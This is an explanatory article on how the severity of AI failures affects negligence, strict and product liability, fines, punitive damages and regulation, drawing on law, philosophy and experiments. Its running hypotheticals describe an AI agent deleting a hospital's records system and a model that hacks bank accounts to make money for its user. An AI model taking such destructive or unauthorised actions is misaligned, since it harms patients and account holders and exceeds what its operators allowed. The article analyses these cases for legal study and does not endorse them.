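# How the severity of AI failures drives liability, punishment and regulation

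## What severity means and how the law can respond to an AI failure

When an AI system causes harm, courts can make the company behind it pay the victims, regulators can fine the company, prosecutors can bring charges, and legislators can pass new rules for the whole industry. Which of these happens depends partly on the failure's severity, meaning how much harm it did in deaths, injuries, financial losses or lasting damage. A chatbot that loses a shopping list will lead to an apology at most, while software that stops the ventilators in an intensive care unit will probably lead to lawsuits and an official inquiry, and perhaps a new statute.

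Few people object to that pattern itself. The disputes over how far it holds and how much to rely on it center on three questions. Does the response rise with severity, and should it? What happens when the harm exceeds what anybody can pay? Is it safe to wait for the worst failures before writing rules, when governments could write them first?

### One careless release, three outcomes

Suppose a company releases an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Its engineers skip a test that would have shown that the agent sometimes deletes things it shouldn't. In one version, the agent deletes a test file, and somebody soon restores it. In another, it deletes a hospital's records system, and the hospital has to turn ambulances away for two days. In a third, it is about to delete the same system when a technician happens to notice and cuts off its access.

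The severity is trivial in the first version, large in the second and zero in the third. The probabilities were the same in all three, because on the morning of the release nobody knew which version would happen. Expected harm combines severity and probability by multiplying the size of each possible harm by its probability and adding the results. With invented figures, a 10% chance of losing a $1,000 file contributes $100, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $50 million hospital shutdown contributes $50,000. The expected harm is $50,100, nearly all of it from a shutdown that almost certainly won't happen.

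Culpability, the blame the engineers deserve for what they knew and did, is also a separate matter. They made the same decision each time, and the outcomes differed only by luck.

The third version is a near miss, a failure that did little or no harm but could easily have done much more. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from Moltbook, an online platform for AI agents, where security researchers got into an exposed database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The paper rates the resulting harm at 2 to 3 on a five-level scale, and the harm an attacker could have done at 4 to 5.

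Whether an event counts as a near miss can depend on who or what prevented the harm. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported AI harms, accepts near misses, but *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells the database's editors to look for an outside intervention. If a worker cuts the power to a dangerous robot, the event is a near miss. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event usually isn't a near miss, because the safeguard worked as intended. The hospital story therefore counts because the technician intervened, but it would not count if a permission check built into the agent had prevented the harm.

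### Five responses and what triggers them

Compensatory damages are money a court awards to make up for a victim's loss when it finds the defendant liable for that loss. Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation, to punish and deter. In American courts, the victim usually has to prove something worse than ordinary carelessness to get them, such as malice or reckless disregard of a danger. A regulator can fine a company for breaking a rule, often even if the breach hurt no one. Criminal punishment requires a conviction, which for most serious crimes requires proof of a guilty state of mind. Advance regulation, such as licensing, audit and testing requirements, applies before any harm occurs to any company that engages in the regulated activity.

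In the agent example, the hospital can sue for its two lost days. The owner of the test file has nothing worth suing over, and nobody lost anything in the near miss, so the courts will ordinarily award nothing, however reckless the release was. A fine is possible in all three versions if the law required the skipped test, unless the statute applies only above a set death toll or dollar loss, as parts of some AI laws do. A licensing authority could have stopped the release.

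van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, compare these tools for the most capable AI systems. Tort law is the body of law under which injured people sue for compensation, and they value it as a stopgap until regulators act and as a supplement afterwards. It adapts case by case, and an industry has more trouble lobbying many courts than one agency. If forced to choose, however, they would take regulation. One of their reasons is that a company cannot pay out more than it has, so the threat of damages loses its force for the very largest harms.

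### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

A victim who sues needs a legal ground for making the defendant pay. One ground is negligence, under which the defendant is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. American law imposes a general duty of care towards other people's bodies and property, and narrower duties for emotional or reputational harm. To decide what care was reasonable, courts consult precedent, expert opinion, safety statutes and industry practice. A developer that skips a test all its competitors run will have trouble showing that it took reasonable care.

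Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm it caused even if it took reasonable care. Courts apply it to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in populated areas. Severity matters because the size of the risk is one of the factors courts weigh in deciding whether an activity qualifies, along with how far care can reduce the risk, how valuable the activity is and how common it is. Van der Merwe and colleagues think developing frontier AI could conceivably qualify, but courts are reluctant to lengthen the list, and they typically do not hold manufacturers strictly liable for dangerous objects that are no longer in their possession.

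Product liability holds makers and sellers liable for injuries from defective products. It mixes strict rules with negligence-like ones, in a combination that varies by state, though people often call it strict. Whether it covers AI depends first on whether software is a "product". In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found little case law on this question, and the most common answer appeared to be no unless the software was part of a physical object. That answer may change. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that state and federal courts have begun to hear the first major batch of tort suits over general-purpose models.

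The choice between these grounds matters most when an AI system acts in a way that nobody specified. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* describes a hypothetical case in which a user tells a model to make money and the model does so by hacking into bank accounts. Neither the user nor the developer intended or predicted this. Under negligence, the account holders must identify a precaution that the developer should have taken, which is difficult when they cannot see how the company trained and tested the model. They may also lose if the court finds the injury unforeseeable, a test that judges apply quite flexibly. Under strict liability, they would have to prove only that the model caused their loss. Under product liability, the dispute would be about whether the model was defective.

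The choice between strict liability and negligence also determines how closely payment follows severity. If one developer tests its agent thoroughly, another does no testing, and their agents shut down identical hospitals, strict liability makes both developers pay for the whole loss. Under negligence, the careless developer still pays for all of it, but the careful one pays nothing, however severe the shutdown was.

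Ramakrishnan nevertheless defends negligence as the main basis for suits over general-purpose models. He argues that these models do so many different things that the law needs a flexible standard that accounts for their benefits to people other than the developer. He would change negligence law in two ways. Developers would owe a duty of care against economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. Courts would also borrow the "malfunction doctrine" from product liability, letting a plaintiff go before a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model does something closely resembling an intentional tort or a crime, or plainly falls short of the safety that people may legitimately expect. In such cases, including the bank-account case, negligence would come much closer to strict liability, although the jury could still find for the developer.

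He also thinks that, under any liability rule, the prospect of being sued gives a developer a reason not to investigate the dangers of its own model, because investigating them and publishing the findings produces evidence for future plaintiffs. This is a large part of his case for advance regulation, in which officials or neutral experts would check that developers investigate their risks properly.

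### What official definitions count

The most widely used vocabulary for AI failures comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, drew on more than 30 existing frameworks and legal instruments to produce it. They separate harm that has happened (an incident) from harm that plausibly could (a hazard), and then grade each by seriousness. The hospital story, with some variations, fits the grades like this:

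| OECD term | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI hazard | An event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an AI incident | The agent has permission to delete a clinic's appointment calendar |
| Serious AI hazard | The same, where a serious incident or disaster could plausibly follow | The technician stops the agent just before it deletes the hospital's records |
| AI incident | Harm to health, property, communities or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a violation of rights | Ambulances turn back for two days, but no patient comes to serious harm and backups restore the records |
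| Serious AI incident | A death, or a serious form of the harms above | A patient dies in a diverted ambulance |
| AI disaster | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope | The agent disables every hospital in a region |

The third row is debatable. Disruption of infrastructure counts as serious only if it is also irreversible, so a two-day hospital closure does not qualify on that ground, but it could still be considered serious harm to a community. Perset and Aranda leave such judgements to each jurisdiction. They say explicitly that small incidents can add up to a serious one, and that harm to health includes psychological harm.

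*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), a later OECD document, turns these grades into a reporting form with 29 fields. The severity grade is one of seven compulsory fields, while the numbers of deaths and injuries and the economic loss are optional. A report can therefore classify an event as a disaster without giving any of these figures. That may be enough for a monitoring system, but it would be of little use to a court calculating damages.

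Classification systems differ most in how they treat near misses. The OECD classes them as hazards. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, class them as incidents, but note that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025. An older severity scale on the AI Incident Database gave harm and near harm the same grade. Its "severe" grade applied when a small number of people were, or almost were, gravely injured or killed. On that scale, the technician's intervention would not lower the severity. Severity here means the harm that happened, and harm that could have happened is counted in expected harm.

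### Why severity is hard to measure for AI

Counting works well for a plane crash, but many AI harms are spread so thinly that no single event looks serious. When people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of others without their consent, it produced about 6,700 an hour at the peak, according to figures that Gomez and colleagues cite. They suggest that each image alone might score 2 or 3 out of 5, and all of them together 4 or 5. But they also report that the episode scored no higher than 3 in any category under the scale's numerical descriptions. It scored 3 in several categories, and the scale had no way to combine those scores. The higher grade therefore depends on the assessors' judgement, and they acknowledge that others might judge differently.

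Psychological harm is also hard to grade, because distress, dependence and loss of dignity have no units. The severity field in the OECD's AI incident monitor mostly covers physical harm, and its values are hazard, injury and death. Other scales cover more kinds of harm but are less precise. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) used a language model to score incidents in ten categories of harm, from physical injury to privacy, and does not claim that a score in one category is equivalent to the same score in another. In spot checks, the model's severity score differed from a human's by one or two points for roughly 20% of incidents, with more disagreement in the qualitative categories. On a scale from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic"), a two-point difference can separate a minor incident from a grave one.

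Some real harms are ongoing and have no clear starting point. OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of severe mental distress such as psychosis or mania, which *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* estimates to be around 500,000 people. The figure doesn't show how many of them the chatbot made worse, so it can't be used to grade the severity. Gomez and colleagues propose handling such continuing conditions as banks handle fraud, by establishing a normal rate and raising the alarm when the rate, seriousness or distribution of cases changes abnormally. They add that nobody can do this until developers agree on categories and report continuously.

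Other harms come to light late or never, so any early estimate of their severity is a lower bound. If a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank password, the victim may not find out that AI was involved, let alone whose AI it was. If thieves copy a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), the developer may notice the theft but be unable to see what the thieves do with them. Atherton and McGregor's editors date an incident by the harm where they can, and otherwise by a lawsuit or the first public report.

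Finally, AI is seldom the only cause. The AI Incident Database's guide and the European Commission's draft guidance on reporting serious incidents (2025) both use a version of the lawyer's "but-for" test, which is whether the harm would probably have happened without the AI system. Gomez and colleagues think that, in a long series of conversations between a chatbot and a vulnerable person, this question cannot be answered for any single exchange. In the hospital case the answer is clear, because the hospital would have stayed open without the agent. But it would also have stayed open if its own staff had kept a working backup, or if a contractor had not given the agent permission to delete records. The test establishes that the agent was a cause of the two lost days, but a court would need another way to decide how much of the bill the developer should pay.

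## Whether punishment should follow the harm done or the risk taken

Suppose two companies release the agent from the hospital example and skip the same test, so each runs the same 1-in-1,000 risk of a $50 million shutdown. One company's agent closes a hospital, but the other company is lucky because a technician steps in before its agent does the same.

Few people would dispute that the unlucky company should compensate the hospital and that the lucky one has nobody to compensate. People disagree about the penalties that go beyond compensation, which are fines, punitive damages and criminal sentences.

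One argument holds that sanctions should follow the harm done, because a sanction is a response to what somebody did. Only the unlucky company closed a hospital, so the two companies did different things and should face different sanctions. On this view, a company that harmed nobody should face none.

The opposing argument is that people deserve punishment only for what they could control. At release, each company controlled how much danger it created, but neither controlled whether a hospital would close. They made the same choice, so they should face the same sanction.

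Economists call a sanction harm-based if it depends on the harm that occurred, and act-based if it depends on the dangerous act, whether or not harm followed.

### Moral luck

Philosophers call this conflict the problem of moral luck. Bernard Williams coined the term in the 1970s, and he and Thomas Nagel wrote the papers that began the modern debate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls the premise about control the Control Principle, and illustrates the problem with two drivers who forget to have their brakes checked. The brakes fail in both cars, but only one driver finds a child in the road. Most people find the Control Principle plausible, but they seem to place more blame on the driver who hits the child.

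Nagel thought the problem had no solution, because luck affects much more than results. Perhaps the engineers skipped the test because a deadline was close, and a third company would have done the same but never faced such a deadline. Perhaps they are careless because of how they grew up. If we stop judging people for everything they didn't control, eventually there is nothing left to judge. Anybody who uses the Control Principle to reject harm-based sanctions therefore has to explain why they apply it only to results. Michael Zimmerman applies it more widely, and holds that people can be to blame even for what they would freely have done in other circumstances. No court could work that way, but courts have a practical reason to judge only acts, because they can establish that a company skipped a test but can hardly establish what it would have done under a different deadline.

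Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel what Williams called agent-regret, which a bystander won't, and he may want to make amends. We would think less of him if he were indifferent. By the same reasoning, the unlucky company should do more than the lucky one to help the hospital recover. But this reasoning is about making amends, and it doesn't show that the unlucky company deserves a heavier punishment.

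Michael Moore thinks people who cause harm deserve more blame, because this best explains why we resent people more, and feel guiltier ourselves, when harm results. He also thinks the Control Principle gets its appeal from a confusion. When we excuse people for bad luck, we usually have in mind a freak event, such as a sudden violent wind that deflects a bullet. The deletion of a records system is hardly a freak accident when the company skipped a test for deletions.

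Zimmerman argues that the unlucky company is responsible for more things than the lucky one, but is no more to blame. Other philosophers say that we treat results as evidence of how committed or careless somebody was, which we rarely know. On their view, if we knew that two people had acted identically, we would no longer want to treat them differently.

Criminal law is divided on whether punishment should follow the harm done or the risk taken. American law generally punishes murder more severely than attempted murder. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart asked why someone whose attempt fails by accident should get a lighter sentence, when they may be just as dangerous and wicked as someone who succeeds. For at least some offences, the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, prescribes the same punishment for an attempt as for the completed crime.

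If punishment should follow blame, the two-company example favours basing sanctions on the act rather than the harm, but only because it assumes the risks were identical. A real court seldom knows how large a risk was, and a hospital's closure is some evidence of its size.

### When the two kinds of sanction deter equally

Economists mostly set aside what offenders deserve and look for the sanctions that leave society best off, counting the harm, the offenders' gains and the cost of enforcement. Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) revived this approach, which goes back to the eighteenth century. The approach assumes that a potential offender compares the gain from an act with the sanction multiplied by its probability.

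Suppose that 1,000 companies each skip the test and that regulators catch every one of them. On average, one agent will close a hospital.

| | Harm-based sanction | Act-based sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The one company whose agent closes a hospital | All 1,000 companies |
| What each of them pays | $50 million | $50,000 |
| Expected cost of skipping the test | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Total paid, on average | $50 million | $50 million |

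If the test costs $30,000, a company will run it under either system. If it costs $80,000, a company will skip it under either system, which is the better result on these figures because the test would cost more than the harm it prevents. Garoupa and Obidzinski, in *The Scope of Punishment*, also find in their basic model that the two kinds of sanction deter equally if offenders are risk neutral, meaning they care only about the average cost. Act-based sanctions punish more people than harm-based ones. They are very common in regulation, while criminal law more often uses harm-based sanctions.

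The equality no longer holds if the assumptions change. A company with only $5 million can't pay $50 million, so its expected cost under the harm-based sanction falls to $5,000 and it skips the $30,000 test. It could still pay the $50,000 fine, which would give it reason to run the test. A risk-averse company will react more strongly to the harm-based sanction. Larger sanctions also give companies more reason to spend money to escape them. If each case is expensive to bring, punishing one company costs less than punishing 1,000.

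To set the $50,000 fine, a regulator has to know that the risk is 1 in 1,000. If it believes the risk is 1 in 10,000, it will set the fine at $5,000, and companies will skip the test. Under a harm-based sanction, the regulator doesn't need to know the probability, because each company can use its own estimate. This helps if companies know their models better than officials do, but it helps little if nobody has investigated the risk. Shavell (1993), in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, sorts legal tools by when authorities act, who acts and what kind of sanction they use, and concludes that different harms call for different tools.

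### Multiplying damages for the chance of escape

So far, every company that caused harm also had to pay for it. Often the victim never finds out who was responsible, or can't prove it. If an injurer pays for only one in four of the harms it causes, damages equal to the harm will deter too little. The standard remedy is to divide the harm by the probability of liability:

damages = harm ÷ probability of being held liable

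If a company causes $10 million in harm and has a one-in-four chance of being held liable, damages should be $40 million, of which $10 million is compensation and $30 million is punitive. The expected payment is then a quarter of $40 million, which equals the harm. Without this fourfold multiplier, the company would expect to pay only $2.5 million and would not spend $5 million to prevent the harm.

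Polinsky and Shavell (1998) conclude in *Punitive Damages* that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. American courts instead look for malice or recklessness, and the constitutional limits on punitive damages also take account of how reprehensible the conduct was. Under Polinsky and Shavell's rule, a reckless hospital shutdown that everybody traces to the right company within a day would call for no punitive damages. A merely careless agent that helps criminals steal bank passwords would call for damages set at a large multiple of the harm, because most victims never learn that AI was involved. To set that multiple, a court would have to estimate how many such cases never came to light, which is difficult.

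The probability in this multiplier is the chance that a company pays once it has caused harm, not the chance that harm occurs, so applying it to the two companies' luck would be a mistake. The lucky company hasn't escaped liability, because it caused no shutdown. If courts divided the $50 million by 1 in 1,000, they would charge the unlucky company $50 billion, and the expected cost of each release would be $50 million, as if disaster were certain.

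### Why penalties must keep rising

A penalty also affects what offenders do after they have decided to break the law. If the penalty is heavier for a worse offence, they have an extra reason not to commit the worse one, an effect called marginal deterrence. George Stigler, who brought this point into modern economics in 1970, observed that a thief who would lose his hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. The economics blog Freakonomics traces the idea to Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516), which warns that hanging thieves as well as murderers encourages a thief to kill his victim, who is also the witness.

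Suppose an agent has deleted one hospital's records and is starting on nine others, and the company would lose $2 million in business by switching it off. If the fine is the same for one hospital as for ten, it gives the company no reason to switch the agent off. A fine that rises with each further hospital does. But it may also give the company a reason to destroy the logs, as More's thief had a reason to kill the witness, unless destroying them carries a still higher penalty.

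How steeply penalties should rise with harm depends on how authorities catch offenders. Shavell's *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* shows that penalties may need to rise more steeply when people choose among several harmful acts, provided that each act carries the same chance of being caught. If authorities can instead direct their efforts at particular acts, the best penalties for different acts are equal. His *Specific Versus General Enforcement of Law* shows that when the same officers catch many kinds of offender, as police on patrol do, the best penalties are low for small harms and rise with the harm. An agency that inspects AI companies for every kind of failure would be in a similar position.

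Marginal deterrence doesn't favor harm-based sanctions over act-based ones, because it concerns choices and both kinds of sanction can respond to choices. Leaving the agent running is a separate dangerous act from skipping the test, so a regulator could fine each one. An act-based system that imposed only a single fixed fine at release would not deter a company from leaving the agent running.

### How outcomes affect people's judgement

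Outcomes influence the juries and officials who decide cases, even when the legal question is about conduct. In experiments published by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey in 1988, people rated a doctor's decision to perform a risky operation. The stated odds were the same, but people rated the decision lower when they read that the patient had died. Psychologists call this outcome bias. Kneer and Machery's *No luck for moral luck* (2019) cites these experiments and Jennifer Robbennolt's 2000 meta-analysis of earlier studies as evidence that outcomes affect moral judgement. The size of the effect seems to depend on what people are asked to judge. Fiery Cushman reported in 2008 that outcomes strongly affected blame and punishment but had only a marginal effect on whether people called an act wrong or impermissible.

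Kneer and Machery noticed that most such experiments showed each participant only one outcome. In their own experiments, a mother leaves her two-year-old beside a full bath for five minutes to answer the phone. In one version the child drowns, and in the other he is fine. When 196 people each read one version, those who read about the drowning recommended more punishment, with a standardised difference of 0.79, which psychologists consider large. The difference for blame was about half that. But when 95 people read both versions, 87% gave the two mothers the same blame score, and 64% gave them the same punishment score. In a further experiment, 89 people compared the mothers directly, and only about half agreed they deserved equal punishment.

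Most people seem to accept the Control Principle for blame once they see the lucky and unlucky cases side by side, but many still want punishment to depend on the harm done. This partly contradicts Cushman, who grouped blame with punishment. It also weakens Moore's argument, since the extra blame he wants to explain mostly disappears on reflection.

Another experiment, with 566 people, suggests that people who see only one outcome give it so much weight because harm makes the risk look larger and the person who took it more negligent. Participants who read that the child drowned put the probability of an accident at 59% on average, compared with 47% for those who read that the child was fine. They were also more likely to say that the mother should have known the danger, although they didn't think she had actually known more. Kneer and Machery repeated the work with a toymaker who doesn't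 test his paint for lead, which is similar to a developer skipping a safety test.

Jurors are in a similar position to the people who read only one story. They hear about the release that closed a hospital, but not about the hundreds of identical releases that did no harm. Negligence is supposed to depend on what a company should have foreseen at the time, but jurors who know the result will probably overestimate the risk. A negligence rule may therefore depend more on the harm done in practice than it does in theory.

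Larger harms don't reliably bring heavier punishment. Nordgren and McDonnell (2011), in *The Scope-Severity Paradox*, had 60 people read about a fraud with either 3 or 30 victims. Those who read about 30 victims considered the crime less severe and recommended less punishment. The researchers then examined ten years of American jury verdicts and found that juries awarded higher punitive damages when fewer people were harmed. They attribute this to empathy, which a few identifiable victims arouse more easily than a crowd.

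The jury data have other possible explanations. A Guardian column, reproduced in the British trade union federation's article *Multiple killers face lower penalties*, points out that companies that harm many people may be larger and have better lawyers. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the identified victim effect* also casts doubt on the empathy explanation. It repeated a well-known experiment with 2,003 people and found no evidence that they favoured a single identified victim, although that experiment was about donations. People's sensitivity to numbers also depends on how they make the comparison. In *Reluctance to Downplay Harm* (2022), which reports four experiments with 2,931 people, participants condemned two wrongs more equally if they judged the greater one first, apparently because they didn't want to seem to play down the lesser one. This evidence doesn't prove that juries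 are lenient about mass harm, but it is a reason not to rely on their instincts to scale penalties.

### Experiments on AI harms

Recent experiments on AI have mostly studied who gets the blame. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) used nearly the same case as van der Merwe and colleagues, in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts to make money for its user. The 50 participants blamed the AI more than the user and thought the AI was better able to foresee the result.

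No court can fine an AI system, so someone else must bear the blame. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 mock jurors to divide fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the system itself. About 36% assigned some fault to the system. The researchers then told the jurors that the system could not legally bear fault and asked them to divide it again. Some of the system's share moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the cases in which jurors had blamed the system, depending on how the researchers measured it. Under both kinds of sanction, a deploying company that sheds part of the blame will pay for less than the harm it caused.

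Severity itself has received less attention. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) varied it in a study with 602 people. A loan officer worked with either an AI system or a human colleague, and the pair made either a harmful error, falsifying clients' financial information, or a minor one, mixing up file numbers. Participants used a slider to divide responsibility between the officer and their partner. They assigned the officer about 65 out of 100 when the partner was an AI system, whether the harm was high or low, and a little over half when the partner was human. But the slider measured only each partner's share, not whether total responsibility increased with the harm. The two errors also differ in kind, since falsifying records sounds deliberate and mixing up file numbers doesn't. The study is therefore weak evidence that severity has no effect on blame for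 AI failures.

### What this means for near misses

Under harm-based sanctions, the lucky company pays nothing. This doesn't weaken deterrence as long as the unlucky company pays in full, because every company that skipped the test faced the same 1-in-1,000 chance of a $50 million bill. Adding a $50,000 fine for each skipped test would charge companies twice for the same risk, and some would spend too much on precautions or abandon useful products. The deterrence case for penalising near misses is much stronger when the unlucky company couldn't pay the whole bill. The law professor Gabriel Weil has based a proposal on that shortfall.

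Under act-based sanctions, the lucky and unlucky companies pay the same fine, and so does a company that skipped the test and had no incident, since it created the same risk. The near miss matters only as evidence that the test was skipped, though it may also show that the danger was larger than anyone thought. If a permission check built into the agent prevented the deletion, the risk was smaller to begin with and the fine should be smaller too, but the fine should not be reduced because a technician happened to be watching.

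The size of an act-based penalty should also depend on how likely the harm was, not just on the worst that could have happened. Gomez and colleagues gave the potential harm of the Moltbook breach a high grade, but a fine based only on that grade would treat the worst case as certain. The researchers who got into Moltbook did so easily, which suggests that an attacker could have too, but this doesn't establish how likely the harm was.

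Officials may also neglect near misses because they caused no harm. In the patient-safety study *Investigators are human too*, members of the public, hospital staff and experts judged the same kinds of incident with different outcomes. Their average score for how important it was to investigate rose from 4.09 when there was little or no harm to 4.73 when the patient died. Scores for staff responsibility rose less, from 2.99 to 3.25. If AI regulators react the same way, they will investigate least when they could learn about a danger before anybody is hurt.

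Finally, the company is often the only party that knows about a near miss, and a fine gives it a reason to keep quiet. That reason gets stronger when the fine is multiplied. If only a quarter of near misses come to light, the formula turns a $50,000 fine into a $200,000 one. One solution is to fine companies for the skipped test and add a heavier penalty for concealing a near miss, with a reduction for those that report promptly. That way, a company that has already skipped the test still has something to gain by admitting what happened.

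## How damages, fines and sentences rise with harm under current law

Current law contains both harm-based and act-based sanctions, which respond differently when a failure gets worse. Suppose the agent closes the hospital and causes a $50 million loss. If the loss had been $500 million, some of the developer's payments would have been ten times larger and others would have stayed the same.

### Compensation and the losses it leaves out

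Compensation comes closest to rising in proportion to harm. If a developer is liable to a hospital, it owes ten times as much when the hospital proves a loss of $500 million instead of $50 million. But courts award damages for only some kinds of loss, so a very harmful failure can lead to a small claim.

American courts generally reject negligence claims for pure economic loss, meaning lost money that doesn't result from injury to the claimant or damage to their property. A pharmacy across the road from the hospital that loses two days' trade will ordinarily get nothing. In 1931 Benjamin Cardozo, then chief judge of New York's highest court, gave the classic reason, that such claims could expose defendants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The hospital is in a better position, but it may have to persuade a court that deleted records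 are damaged property, or else rely on its contract with the developer. Software contracts often cap the seller's liability at roughly what the customer paid, and van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a contract can sometimes limit the ordinary duty of care as well.

Patients who were frightened during the two days but not hurt will usually get nothing either, because the duty to avoid causing emotional harm is narrow. Ramakrishnan proposes a wider duty of care that would cover some losses of both kinds.

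Compensation doesn't closely follow severity, even when people die. English law provides a fixed sum for bereavement, set by the government at £15,120 in 2020. Beyond that, relatives mostly recover lost financial support. A defendant can therefore owe far more for a patient who survives but needs lifelong care than for one who dies.

Diffuse harms are even harder to get compensation for. A loss of $50 to each of a million people also adds up to $50 million, but none of them has much reason to hire a lawyer unless a court lets them sue as a group. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that some harms to society, such as interference in an election, don't cause injuries or property damage that anybody could sue over. Having to sue across borders can deter even a single victim with an obvious grievance. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of an Australian regional mayor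 who considered suing OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. The claim never went ahead, but it raised the questions of which country's courts should hear it and whose law they should apply.

Judges sometimes limit liability because a disaster is so large. In 1977 a blackout left most of New York City without power. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), the state's highest court held that the electricity company, Consolidated Edison, owed nothing to a 77-year-old tenant who had fallen on a dark basement staircase, although the company had been grossly negligent. The tenant bought the electricity for his own flat, but his landlord bought it for the stairs, and the judges wanted to keep liability within manageable limits. Courts could limit liability for the same reason if an AI failure shut down a whole region's hospitals.

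### Europe's new rules for defective software

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, deals with some of these problems. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that companies put on the market after that date.

The directive defines software, including AI systems, as a product, which settles for Europe a question that American courts are still working through. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Liability doesn't depend on carelessness. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but the directive makes both easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court must presume a defect unless the company proves otherwise. If technical complexity makes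 the proof excessively difficult, a victim may need to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The company has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict this defence.

The earlier directive, from 1985, let countries cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical items with the same defect, at €70 million or more. Germany set its cap at €85 million. Such a cap would have mattered a great deal for AI, because every copy of a model is identical and one defect can injure people in hundreds of places at once. The revised directive has no such cap, so total liability can keep rising with the number of victims.

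The directive still allows claims only by individuals, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and damage to data that isn't used for work at all. A patient who suffered a stroke in a diverted ambulance could sue the developer, but the hospital could not use the directive to recover any of its $50 million, because it is an organisation and its records are professional data.

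The hospital would have to rely on its contract or on national negligence law. A second directive might have helped it with a negligence claim. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have given some similar help with evidence to people suing over the fault of an AI developer or user. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Tran treats both directives as signs that European lawmakers recognise how hard it is for AI victims to prove their cases. Lawmakers have acted on this for injured individuals, but businesses still depend on their own country's rules of proof.

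### Punitive damages and the limit on their size

American courts can add punitive damages, but the Constitution limits the amount. The modern limits date from the U.S. Supreme Court's *BMW of North America, Inc. v. Gore* (1996). Ira Gore, an Alabama man, discovered that BMW had repainted his new car before selling it. The repainting had cost BMW about $600, and its policy was not to tell customers about repairs costing less than 3% of a car's price. A jury put Gore's loss at $4,000 and added $4 million in punitive damages, apparently by multiplying his loss by the roughly 1,000 repainted cars BMW had sold nationwide. Alabama's highest court halved the punitive damages because most of those sales were in other states. Another Alabama jury had awarded no punitive damages in a very similar lawsuit.

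By five votes to four, the justices rejected even the reduced award of $2 million, which was 500 times Gore's loss. They told lower courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the actual or potential harm, and what civil penalties apply to similar conduct. Reprehensibility matters most. It is greater if the harm was physical rather than economic, or if the defendant disregarded people's safety, repeated the conduct or used deceit. Ignoring a known danger to patients would therefore count heavily against a developer. A developer that made a reasonable mistake would normally pay no punitive damages, even if the mistake caused a $500 million loss.

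Because potential harm counts, an award can sometimes exceed a small multiple of the actual loss. The justices cited an earlier case in which they had upheld a $10 million award partly because the defendant's scheme would have cost its victim millions if it had worked. But the standard they quoted refers to harm "likely to result" from the conduct. The risk of a hospital shutdown was only 1 in 1,000 when the company skipped its test, so a court might well refuse to count the shutdown as likely.

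In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court said that few punitive awards would be constitutional if their ratio to compensatory damages was much above single digits. It added that when compensation is already substantial, the limit may be as low as one to one. Curtis Campbell had caused a crash that killed one man and permanently disabled another. His insurer, State Farm, could have settled the claims for $50,000 but went to trial and lost, then told Campbell and his wife that they might want to put up "for sale" signs. State Farm eventually paid the whole judgment, but the couple sued, and a court valued their distress at $1 million. Utah's highest court approved a further $145 million in punitive damages, which the U.S. Supreme Court called excessive.

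The Utah court had argued that State Farm's conduct was so well hidden that it would be punished in only one case out of every 50,000. Courts are often urged to raise damages when wrongdoers are likely to escape punishment, but the U.S. Supreme Court replied that this argument had little to do with the actual harm to the Campbells. The BMW ruling does allow a higher ratio if an injury is hard to detect, so victims of an AI-assisted password theft might get more than nine times their loss, though an award of thousands of times their loss is very unlikely.

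The justices also refused to let Utah punish State Farm for harm to people who weren't part of the case. The trial court had described the harm as "minor to the individual but massive in the aggregate", which would also describe many AI harms. If a chatbot does a little damage to each of a million people and only one of them sues, the punitive damages have to be proportionate to that one person's loss.

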